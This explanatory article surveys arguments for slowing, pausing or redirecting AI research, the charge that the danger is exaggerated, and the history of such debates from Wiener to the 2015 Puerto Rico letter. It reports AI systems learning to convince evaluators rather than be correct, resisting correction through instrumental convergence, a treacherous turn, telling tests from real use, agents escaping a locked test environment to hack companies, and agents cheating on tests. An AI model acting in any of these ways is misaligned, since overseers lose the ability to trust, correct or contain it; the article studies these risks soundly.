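# AI safety as a reason to slow or redirect AI research, and the dispute over whether the danger is exaggerated

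## What is being argued about

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because the systems act against their operators' wishes. Some researchers in the field think the danger is large enough that work on more capable AI should slow down, stop, or change direction. The worst dangers they have in mind are existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their opponents say the warnings are exaggerated, by which they mean at least three different things. People who accept the warnings also disagree about whether those who give them can in good conscience work for, or take money from, the companies that build AI.

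### The argument for slowing down

AI systems may come to outdo people at most mental tasks, including designing better AI systems. Once AI does the research that produces its successors, each advance helps produce the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is starting to happen across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic is one of the frontier companies, which train the most capable models of the day.

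Nobody has a reliable way to achieve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, calls alignment "an open scientific problem" and describes two ways in which training goes wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

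A coin-hunting agent is harmless, but the worry about more capable systems rests on further reasoning, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. So a system with a slightly wrong goal would achieve that goal better if it resisted the people trying to correct it. If it also plans and persuades better than they do, it may succeed. The result would be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

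Bengio and colleagues point out that a system needs more than ability to be dangerous. It must also tend to use its abilities against its overseers, and it must operate somewhere it can do damage, such as with access to networks or permission to move money. It does not have to be conscious or malicious. Testing before release should catch such tendencies, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

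Better testing and training methods take time, and a company that takes the time may lose customers to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. The standard solution is an agreement to slow down together, but Benton adds that companies making one would currently risk antitrust liability.

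Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international report, rejects the idea that the companies are trapped in a race. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he said that the race is "not a law of nature" and that the companies chose it. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because either side in a prisoner's dilemma can slow down at any time, though doing so leaves it worse off.

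Advocates of delay therefore conclude that safety work needs more time than competition will allow, and that someone should secure that time. Delay helps only if people use it for safety work and that work makes progress, so defenders have to show that both would happen. Amodei thinks the work would now make progress because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches the critical level of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

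### Stop, pause, pace, redirect

Four remedies go under the loose name of "slowing AI", and they ask very different things of a person who works in the field.

A stop is a halt with no end date. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. According to the text printed in the AI Safety Newsletter, the ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Researchers working towards superintelligence would have to stop, possibly for their entire careers, but those building narrow medical tools could continue. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, suggested what amounts to the same policy when he offered "don't build one" as a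 reason not to worry about a doomsday computer.

A pause halts the training of AI models above some level of capability, either for a fixed period or until certain conditions are met. The best-known request, made in a 2023 open letter, was for six months. *Coordinated Pausing* instead proposes that frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find them. It cites an early survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. During a pause, researchers would stop large training runs and work on something else, expecting to return to them later.

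Pacing, a term that took hold in 2026, means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance while researchers continue to build frontier models. Amodei defines it as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Benton would count just holding progress at its present rate as a win. The staff statement of July 2026, which has more than 1,200 signatories from frontier companies, also falls under pacing. It seeks tools for setting the pace, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observes that it does not call for a stop or pause.

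Redirecting research moves effort toward safer kinds of AI or toward safety work, whether or not the total shrinks. It means people change subject or employer. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build AI that is safe by design. Companies can also redirect research internally. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to alignment projects. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, so it was both pacing and redirecting its research.

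People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports pacing but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Three meanings of "exaggerated"

The overestimate claim is that catastrophe from AI is much less likely, or much further off, than the warnings suggest. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), for example, grants that alignment is unsolved and that building superintelligence before solving it would be extremely risky. But it argues that superintelligence is remote, saying there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. That argument no longer holds, since Axios reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal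 code. The overestimate claim does not depend on slow progress, though. Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it would turn on its makers, or that it would succeed if it did.

The distraction claim holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms that AI does now, such as biased outputs and the loss of privacy. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, warnings of extinction encourage investment, give technology executives the leading role in policy debates, let companies turn the discussion toward the future, and shift legislators' focus there too. The claim depends heavily on whether attention is fixed, so that more for one worry means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it is and judge the claim largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs.

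Another claim is that people make or amplify the warnings out of self-interest. Saying that a product might end the world can make it sound worth investing in. Alarm may also lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, or its largest firms, more than the public. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

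Critics usually combine the claims that the danger is overestimated, that discussing it is a distraction, and that the warnings are self-interested. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative" and that talking about it takes the focus away from what matters now. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the extinction warnings, has called them a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

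An invented example shows that a warning can be exaggerated, distracting or self-interested without being the other two. Someone warns a river town that it has a one-in-five chance of a ruinous flood within ten years, while the town's old sewers are making people ill. Suppose the warning comes from a retired engineer with nothing to sell, who has misread the gauges, and the true chance is one in a hundred. The council sends a surveyor and keeps mending the sewers. The engineer has overestimated the danger but has distracted nobody and gained nothing. Now suppose the engineer read the gauges correctly, and the council moves its only repair crew from the sewers to a new flood wall. The warning is accurate and disinterested, but people stay ill because of it. Finally, suppose a firm that makes flood barriers gives the warning only to win a contract, but the one-in-five figure is right and the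 sewers have their own budget. That warning is self-interested, but it is neither exaggerated nor a distraction.

The firm's wish for a contract does not affect the height of the river, but it does affect how much weight a council with no other evidence should give the firm's warning. Suppose the councillors start by giving the danger a 10% chance of being real. A warning from an honest engineer, who would give one in 80% of cases where the danger was real and 20% of cases where it was not, should raise their estimate to about 31% (0.08 divided by 0.26). A warning from a firm that would give one 95% of the time either way should leave the estimate at 10%. Showing that a speaker has a motive can therefore cancel the speaker's testimony, but it is not evidence of safety, so the councillors have no reason to go below 10%. Once an independent surveyor has read the gauges, the firm's motive hardly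 matters.

At the Security Council, Bengio granted that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour in question. OpenAI disclosed the best-known episode in July 2026. According to Axios, its agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Bengio's is the right kind of answer, but outsiders cannot confirm a forecast of extinction in the way they can confirm what the agents did.

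People can also have an interest in playing down the danger. Brookings discloses that Meta, which builds AI models, is one of its donors. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute. Neither tie shows a mistake in the reasoning, which any reader can check. Such ties matter more when readers can't check, for instance when a company describes a model that nobody outside has seen. The motive also need not be financial. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, believing "what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved.

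### Two charges of selling out

One charge is that researchers who accept industry or military funding may drift, without noticing, toward questions the funder likes and away from findings it would dislike. This charge can also apply to researchers who build nothing, such as a university ethicist in a company-funded post. Disclosing the funding and publishing work that others can check partly address the charge, because it is essentially a doubt about the researcher's judgement.

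The other charge is that people are helping to build what they themselves call dangerous. This charge would apply even if they were unpaid, and disclosure does not answer it. The usual defence compares their work with what would happen without them. Benton describes former colleagues who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Amodei makes the same comparison for a whole company, arguing that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company by setting standards that rivals then copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that races to lead on safety also induces the others to race.

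Bengio concedes that staff at frontier companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he urges those who put safety first to leave anyway because he thinks safety efforts there are not slowing the race enough. The disagreement depends on facts that are hard to observe from outside, especially who would replace the people who leave and whether the safety team changes what the company does. Salaried safety researchers usually face both charges together, which is one reason people confuse them.

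### The parties

The frontier companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the systems, and the chief executives of all three have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their safety researchers work on aligning and testing the models, and disagree about whether to stay at the companies. Independent evaluators such as METR, which Benton was about to join, assess the companies' systems. The Future of Life Institute and its allies campaign for a prohibition. Bengio and others want research redirected into organisations that don't answer to shareholders.

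Skeptics such as Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have questioned whether the prevailing methods lead to general intelligence. Gebru and campaigners at groups such as Human Rights Watch emphasize AI's present harms. Governments have to decide whether to make any of the remedies binding, and some American state lawmakers have already sponsored laws on frontier AI. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all".

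## 1947 to 2000: the first calls to hold research back

### Wiener's refusal

Scientists were arguing about whether to help build dangerous machines before AI had a name. During the Second World War Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a paper for the government's National Defense Research Committee. After the war a guided missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener refused in a letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He also thought the atomic bomb had shown that scientists who do such work end up giving unlimited power to the people they trust least with it. According to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, in January 1947 Wiener also cancelled a talk at an MIT symposium on calculating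 machines because the military was paying for the event.

Wiener knew the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and he called his protest "pro forma". In *Pure Science*, the socialist journalist Fenwick (1947) thought the refusal honourable but of limited use, and added that critics with lower moral standards and better logic had attacked it successfully.

A year later, Wiener himself made the critics' argument in a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948). He wrote that he and his colleagues could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would only leave the work to the least responsible engineers. Benton's former colleagues give the same argument for staying at frontier companies, but Wiener concluded that scientists should explain to the public where the work was heading and confine their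 own efforts to fields far from war, such as physiology. In today's terms, he was redirecting his own research without expecting to slow anyone else's.

### The genie and the checkers program

In 1947, Wiener worried about the people who would own the machines. By 1960 he also worried about machines that their owners could not control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing had already raised this possibility. Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) explained why people might not do so in time.

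Wiener started from a program that IBM had developed to play checkers. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the pieces gained and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights would have best matched wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a machine can go beyond its designer's limits even if every part of it is understandable in principle, because understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to finish its task.

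People correct a machine by watching what it does and reacting, so an off switch helps only if they know in time that they should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

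The danger therefore arises only when a machine has been given the wrong purpose and also runs too fast for its operator to step in in time. Wiener's gravest case, a machine for nuclear war, combined both failures. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but the country might not survive.

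He rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better, though he did not ask for a halt. He wrote that science takes so long to show its consequences that a single researcher sees only a small part of them.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the checkers machine had beaten, published his refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his central claim, that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He said that to think otherwise was to believe in magic or that human will is an illusion.

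Samuel's argument answers part of Wiener's article, the comparison of intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It does not answer the example of the bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner without having a will. Wiener expected trouble precisely from "subsidiary intentions," since a machine can correctly derive a ruinous step from a badly worded order. Samuel could fairly blame the person who gave the order, but assigning blame does not prevent the bankruptcy.

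Neither Wiener nor Samuel changed his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for an edition of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later view as an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. Two decades without disaster are some evidence against anyone who expected one in that time. But Wiener had tied the danger to machines becoming more capable and harder to follow, and the computers of 1981 did little that people could not interrupt.

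### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, was already tired of Samuel's kind of answer. Good (1962) wrote that the cliché about computers doing only what they are programmed to do was wearing thin, now that they played draughts and proved theorems. His own argument concerned what would happen if machines went on improving. It reached its best-known form in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and runs as follows:

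1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those could do the same in turn. There would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
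5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, though a machine that beats any one designer might still lose to the thousands of people in an industry. The fourth needs an extra assumption, because later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Suppose that a machine with a score of 100 on some scale of design ability builds a successor that scores 110, and that each later gain is half the one before. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20, so the score levels off at 120. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total is *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. Good's argument shows that machines could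 take over the work of improvement, but not whether *r* would be below 1, so people who accept every other step can still disagree about the fourth.

The condition in the fifth step is also peculiar because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, so they would have to trust it before they could check it. Good had been more explicit in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He did not say how to do this, and Nick Bostrom's later work is largely about that question.

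Good still did not want to slow down, and he opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He seems to have changed his mind later. James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in a 1998 autobiographical note Good suspected "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping a machine takeover.

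### The research Weizenbaum wanted left undone

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked colleagues to give up particular lines of research. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed as questions. He was dismayed at how seriously people took it. As 99% Invisible recounts, some in medicine hoped that such programs would make treatment cheaper and easier to get, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby went on developing them for years.

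Weizenbaum's answer was *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach, as he reminded his critics, but he argued that this intelligence would always be alien in some human matters because a computer would not grow up as a person does. More importantly, he thought there were things a computer should not do even if it could do them well.

He named two kinds of project. He called the first kind obscene, meaning that merely contemplating them should disgust a civilised person. His examples were a proposal to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, and any project, such as Colby's, to replace people with machines in work that calls for respect, understanding and love. The second kind was applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. He thought researchers should leave these alone unless they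 met a pressing human need that nothing else could readily meet.

Weizenbaum's main example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which he singled out because of who was paying for it and who would use it. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was funding a large programme and, he wrote, saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". He also expected governments and other large organizations to use working systems to listen in on people. In support, Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency monitored virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorted it by computer. He reasoned that the agency left out telephone calls only because its computers could not yet follow speech. He saw no pressing problem that the technology would help to solve.

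Weizenbaum harshly criticised colleagues who took the military's money without asking what it was for. He wrote that those who kept talking of "knowledge for its own sake" were using the slogan for "self-serving ends". A University of St Andrews lecture on *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel able to object on moral grounds, so they proposed scattering landmines widely instead. Weizenbaum thought they could give such advice because they were so far from the people whom the mines would maim. He had worked under military funding himself, since ARPA also funded the MIT project where he wrote ELIZA.

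Most of the dangers in Weizenbaum's book come from machines that do what their owners want. He is therefore more a forerunner of the critics who now stress AI's present harms than of those who fear loss of control.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ran a laboratory at Stanford that also depended on ARPA funding. In the spring of 1976 he circulated drafts of "An Unreasonable Book", his review of Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and he and Weizenbaum argued over them by email.

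McCarthy (1976) first complained, in a draft, that Weizenbaum's book was hard to interpret because Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. The complaint has some basis, since Sarasin (2022), rereading the whole book more than forty years later, also found it sweeping and contradictory. But McCarthy then attributed to Weizenbaum the claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and Weizenbaum could quote a passage from his book to the contrary. In the version published in Physics Today (1977), McCarthy correctly acknowledged that Weizenbaum set no limit except where the task was to understand human beings. McCarthy challenged that exception by pointing out that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experience from others, yet come to see the world in much the same way. The example weakens the claim that different experience must produce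 an alien mind, though such people still share a human body and a human upbringing.

McCarthy asked what could be wrong with a psychotherapy program that cured people, provided that doctors tested it for effectiveness and side effects as they would a drug. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that a patient treated by a machine would learn to see himself as an object. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that lobotomy does not cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. This answers the objection about patients, because a trial could look for damage to how they see themselves. It does not answer Weizenbaum's other worry, that the practice would degrade a whole culture's idea of a person, because no trial of patients would measure that. McCarthy himself thought it was premature to work on a computer therapist.

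The worst misunderstanding was over speech recognition. In his draft McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of saying that the Defense Department funded the research in order to snoop on telephone calls, and called the claim baseless and malicious. Weizenbaum had said that the sponsor wanted an automated battlefield, and the snooping was his own prediction of what would follow. McCarthy's defence of the officials' motives, even if justified, therefore did not answer that prediction. His remarks about benefits were more relevant. He suggested that many household uses of computers might need speech recognition, and observed that no committee looking for solutions to known problems had invented the telephone. Both men were right about the uses. Millions of people now dictate to their devices, including many who cannot type, and *The Intercept* reported in 2015, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden,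 that the National Security Agency was turning recorded calls into searchable text. Weizenbaum's test of pressing need would have counted the surveillance but missed most of the benefits of dictation.

McCarthy also asked how "obscene" was defined, who would apply the word, and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty. He feared that officials or activist groups would use such a vague standard to gain power over research they disliked. His argument against a licensing authority is hard to answer, but Weizenbaum had not proposed one. Weizenbaum wrote that people don't need experts to tell them what is moral, and he appealed to each scientist's conscience. The weakness of such an appeal, which Wiener had conceded in 1947, is that people who don't share the scruple will continue the research.

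One of McCarthy's questions bears directly on later proposals for a pause. Biologists had recently held back from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and Weizenbaum wanted to go further and exempt life from being treated as an object. McCarthy noted that the biologists had worried only about something infectious escaping from the laboratory. A restriction based on that worry can end once a laboratory is safe enough, but better containment could never satisfy Weizenbaum, because he objected to the attitude behind the work.

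The rest of the quarrel extended beyond the book. McCarthy had linked Weizenbaum to the new left, and later offered to drop the phrase. McCarthy also defended the Defense Department because he thought scientists' estrangement from it had harmed the country, while Weizenbaum thought the department was bad on the whole. McCarthy admitted that neither of them had much new to say about the department.

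Other readers in the field were less hostile to the book's substance. Kuipers wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976) that shrill accusations had obscured important concerns. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) welcomed the challenge to "sharpen our moral criteria". The physicist Daniel Greenberger complained in Physics Today's *Book-review complaint* (1977) that McCarthy should not have been the reviewer, since the book attacked his work. "It's a clear case of letting the wolf tend the sheep", he wrote. McCarthy certainly had an interest in the outcome, but Weizenbaum was able to expose his mistakes by pointing to the relevant page.

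### Joy's proposal to relinquish whole fields

Weizenbaum had objected to particular projects. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went much further in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines.

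Joy argued that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities that governments can watch, whereas the new technologies might need little more than knowledge, so small groups could cause enormous harm. Their products might also copy themselves, and then a single mistake or attack would keep spreading. Because controlling materials would no longer be enough, Joy proposed "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which he called relinquishment. He took the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and thought inspectors could verify the new limits, with difficulty, if scientists also adopted a code of conduct and reported violations. The treaties are weaker precedents than they seem, because they ban weapons and leave biology and chemistry open, whereas Joy wanted to restrict some of the research itself.

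He wrote that his own software might be used to build the machines that would replace humanity, and that he would be obliged to stop if he came to believe his work made the world more dangerous. He stayed at Sun until 2003.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted narrow limits, such as a ban on devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He argued that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people, which Wiener had also feared in 1948.

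John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, attacked Joy's forecast in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They argued that Joy had followed the technology forward as if nothing around it would change. In practice, governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements push back as a technology spreads, and change what it becomes. In the 1950s some people expected nuclear power to run every home and others expected it to end civilisation, and society's response helped prevent both. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable until public opposition in Europe forced companies to retreat. Brown and Duguid also thought, correctly in 2000, that robots were still a very long way from being able to take over.

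Brown and Duguid's historical examples are good evidence that straight-line forecasts go wrong. They are weaker evidence against holding research back, because the correction in the case of modified food came from people slowing the technology down. Joy could reply that a treaty and a code of conduct are social institutions too. Opponents of nuclear power and modified food also had years to organise while the technology was already in use, and could change the rules after something went wrong. In Joy's worst cases, such as the escape of a self-copying device, they would not have that time. Brown and Duguid doubted that anyone was close to building such a device, and Joy had offered little evidence of when somebody would.

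## 2000 to 2016: from stopping research to redirecting it

### Yudkowsky stops his own project

Three months after Joy's article appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He later explained why he had seen no reason to wait. He had reasoned that if moral values were real, a superintelligence would probably discover the correct ones, and if they were not, a world in which the machine killed everyone would be no worse than any other. The argument is incomplete because a machine could work out what is right and still pursue whatever goal its programmers had given it.

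Within a year, Yudkowsky saw part of the problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described design features meant to make an AI benevolent, but he still planned to proceed at full speed. He changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had never really believed the project could fail. He had good arguments for tolerating the risk, but he recognised that neither good arguments nor being more careful than his rivals would protect him if he stepped on a landmine. He resolved not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. This meant telling people "I'm not ready to write code", which he said lost him status in a field that respected working programs.

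Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design for the machine would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome is good. That is a sound reason not to launch an unsafe machine, but it doesn't protect anyone from an unsafe machine that somebody else launches. Like Legg, Amodei argued in 2026 that safety researchers need something concrete to study.

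### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The fear of being overtaken also counts against bans. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had discussed the matter with Joy and shared his alarm about self-copying devices. But Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that people probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that a few people break may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because the damage is limited, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying devices could wipe out humanity.

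People can influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to hold back biological weapons and the means of delivering them.

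The order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a terrorist could build a certain virus in 10 years, but a vaccine against it is 15 years away. People would be unprotected for five years. If funders bring the vaccine forward by three years and export controls delay the virus by three, the vaccine arrives in year 12 and the virus in year 13, without any permanent ban.

The principle is harder to apply when the same experiment advances both safe and dangerous technology. Bostrom himself described Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones, and they published the work openly. A funder would probably have classed the project as safe because its aim was pest control.

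The principle also does not settle what to do about AI. In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end, yet he wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point, and that it could then help them defend against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. By 2014 he gave more weight to preparation. The total risk from some dangers, such as asteroid strikes, grows with every year that people remain exposed to them, which favours haste. But the danger of creating superintelligence comes mostly when it is first created, and extra years beforehand could reduce it. Bostrom had already tried in 2003 to estimate how much would be lost through delay.

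### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these scattered worries into a single argument, and attention from Bill Gates and Elon Musk brought it to an audience far beyond philosophy. Its premise is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have no goal except making paper clips. It would still have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because of instrumental convergence. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the young Yudkowsky was wrong to expect good values to come with intelligence.

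Bostrom also argued that an engineer could not simply build such a machine, watch how it behaved and correct it. While the machine is weak, cooperating serves almost any goal, because misbehaviour would get it shut down. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn. If he was right, a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence about a machine that understood its position. A sceptic could fairly complain that this makes the theory hard to refute, since both a safe machine and a treacherous one would pass the test. Inspecting a machine's internal workings might show which kind it was, but nobody in 2014 had a machine capable of such a plan, so the argument rested on reasoning about incentives.

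In the book, Bostrom divided safeguards into limits on what a machine can do, such as cutting it off from the outside world, and ways of shaping its goals. He expected limits to fail eventually against a machine much cleverer than the people who set them. The machine's goals therefore had to be right, and since nobody could write out human values as code, it would need some way of learning them. This gave researchers who accepted the danger a technical problem to work on, which neither Weizenbaum nor Joy had offered.

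### Russell's proposal to change the goal of the field

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harder for AI researchers to dismiss as an outsider, because many of them had learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Russell thought the field had assumed for fifty years that more intelligence is always better, and he wanted it to aim for machines that are provably beneficial to people. He liked to point out that civil engineers have no separate subject called "bridges that don't fall down". On this view, researchers who worry about AI do not have to leave the field or slow it, because their work succeeds only if the machines are safe.

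Russell's idea was that a machine should be unsure what people want and should treat their behaviour as evidence. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), he and three Berkeley colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked out what such uncertainty does to the problem of switching a machine off. Let *u* be the value of some action to a person. The robot does not know *u*, and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which is worth the average of *u* over the possibilities, written E[*u*].
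- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch. If the person knows *u* and chooses correctly, this is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], because the person stops every harmful action and allows every good one.

Deferring is always worth at least as much as the better alternative. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while deferring is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, something Turing and Wiener had doubted people could count on.

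The result depends on the robot being uncertain about *u*, because a robot that is already certain gains nothing by asking. It also depends on how often the person is right. In this example, if the person chooses wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot does better to ignore them. The largest gap is that the robot in the game already wants what is best for the person. The theorem shows why such a robot would accept correction, but not how to train a real system to have that aim.

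### The letter of January 2015

Russell's framing suited a much broader coalition. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, gathered about 80 researchers, executives and other experts in Puerto Rico, and kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. According to the institute's *2015 a year in review*, relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, but by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter. The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) credits Russell with drafting the letter.

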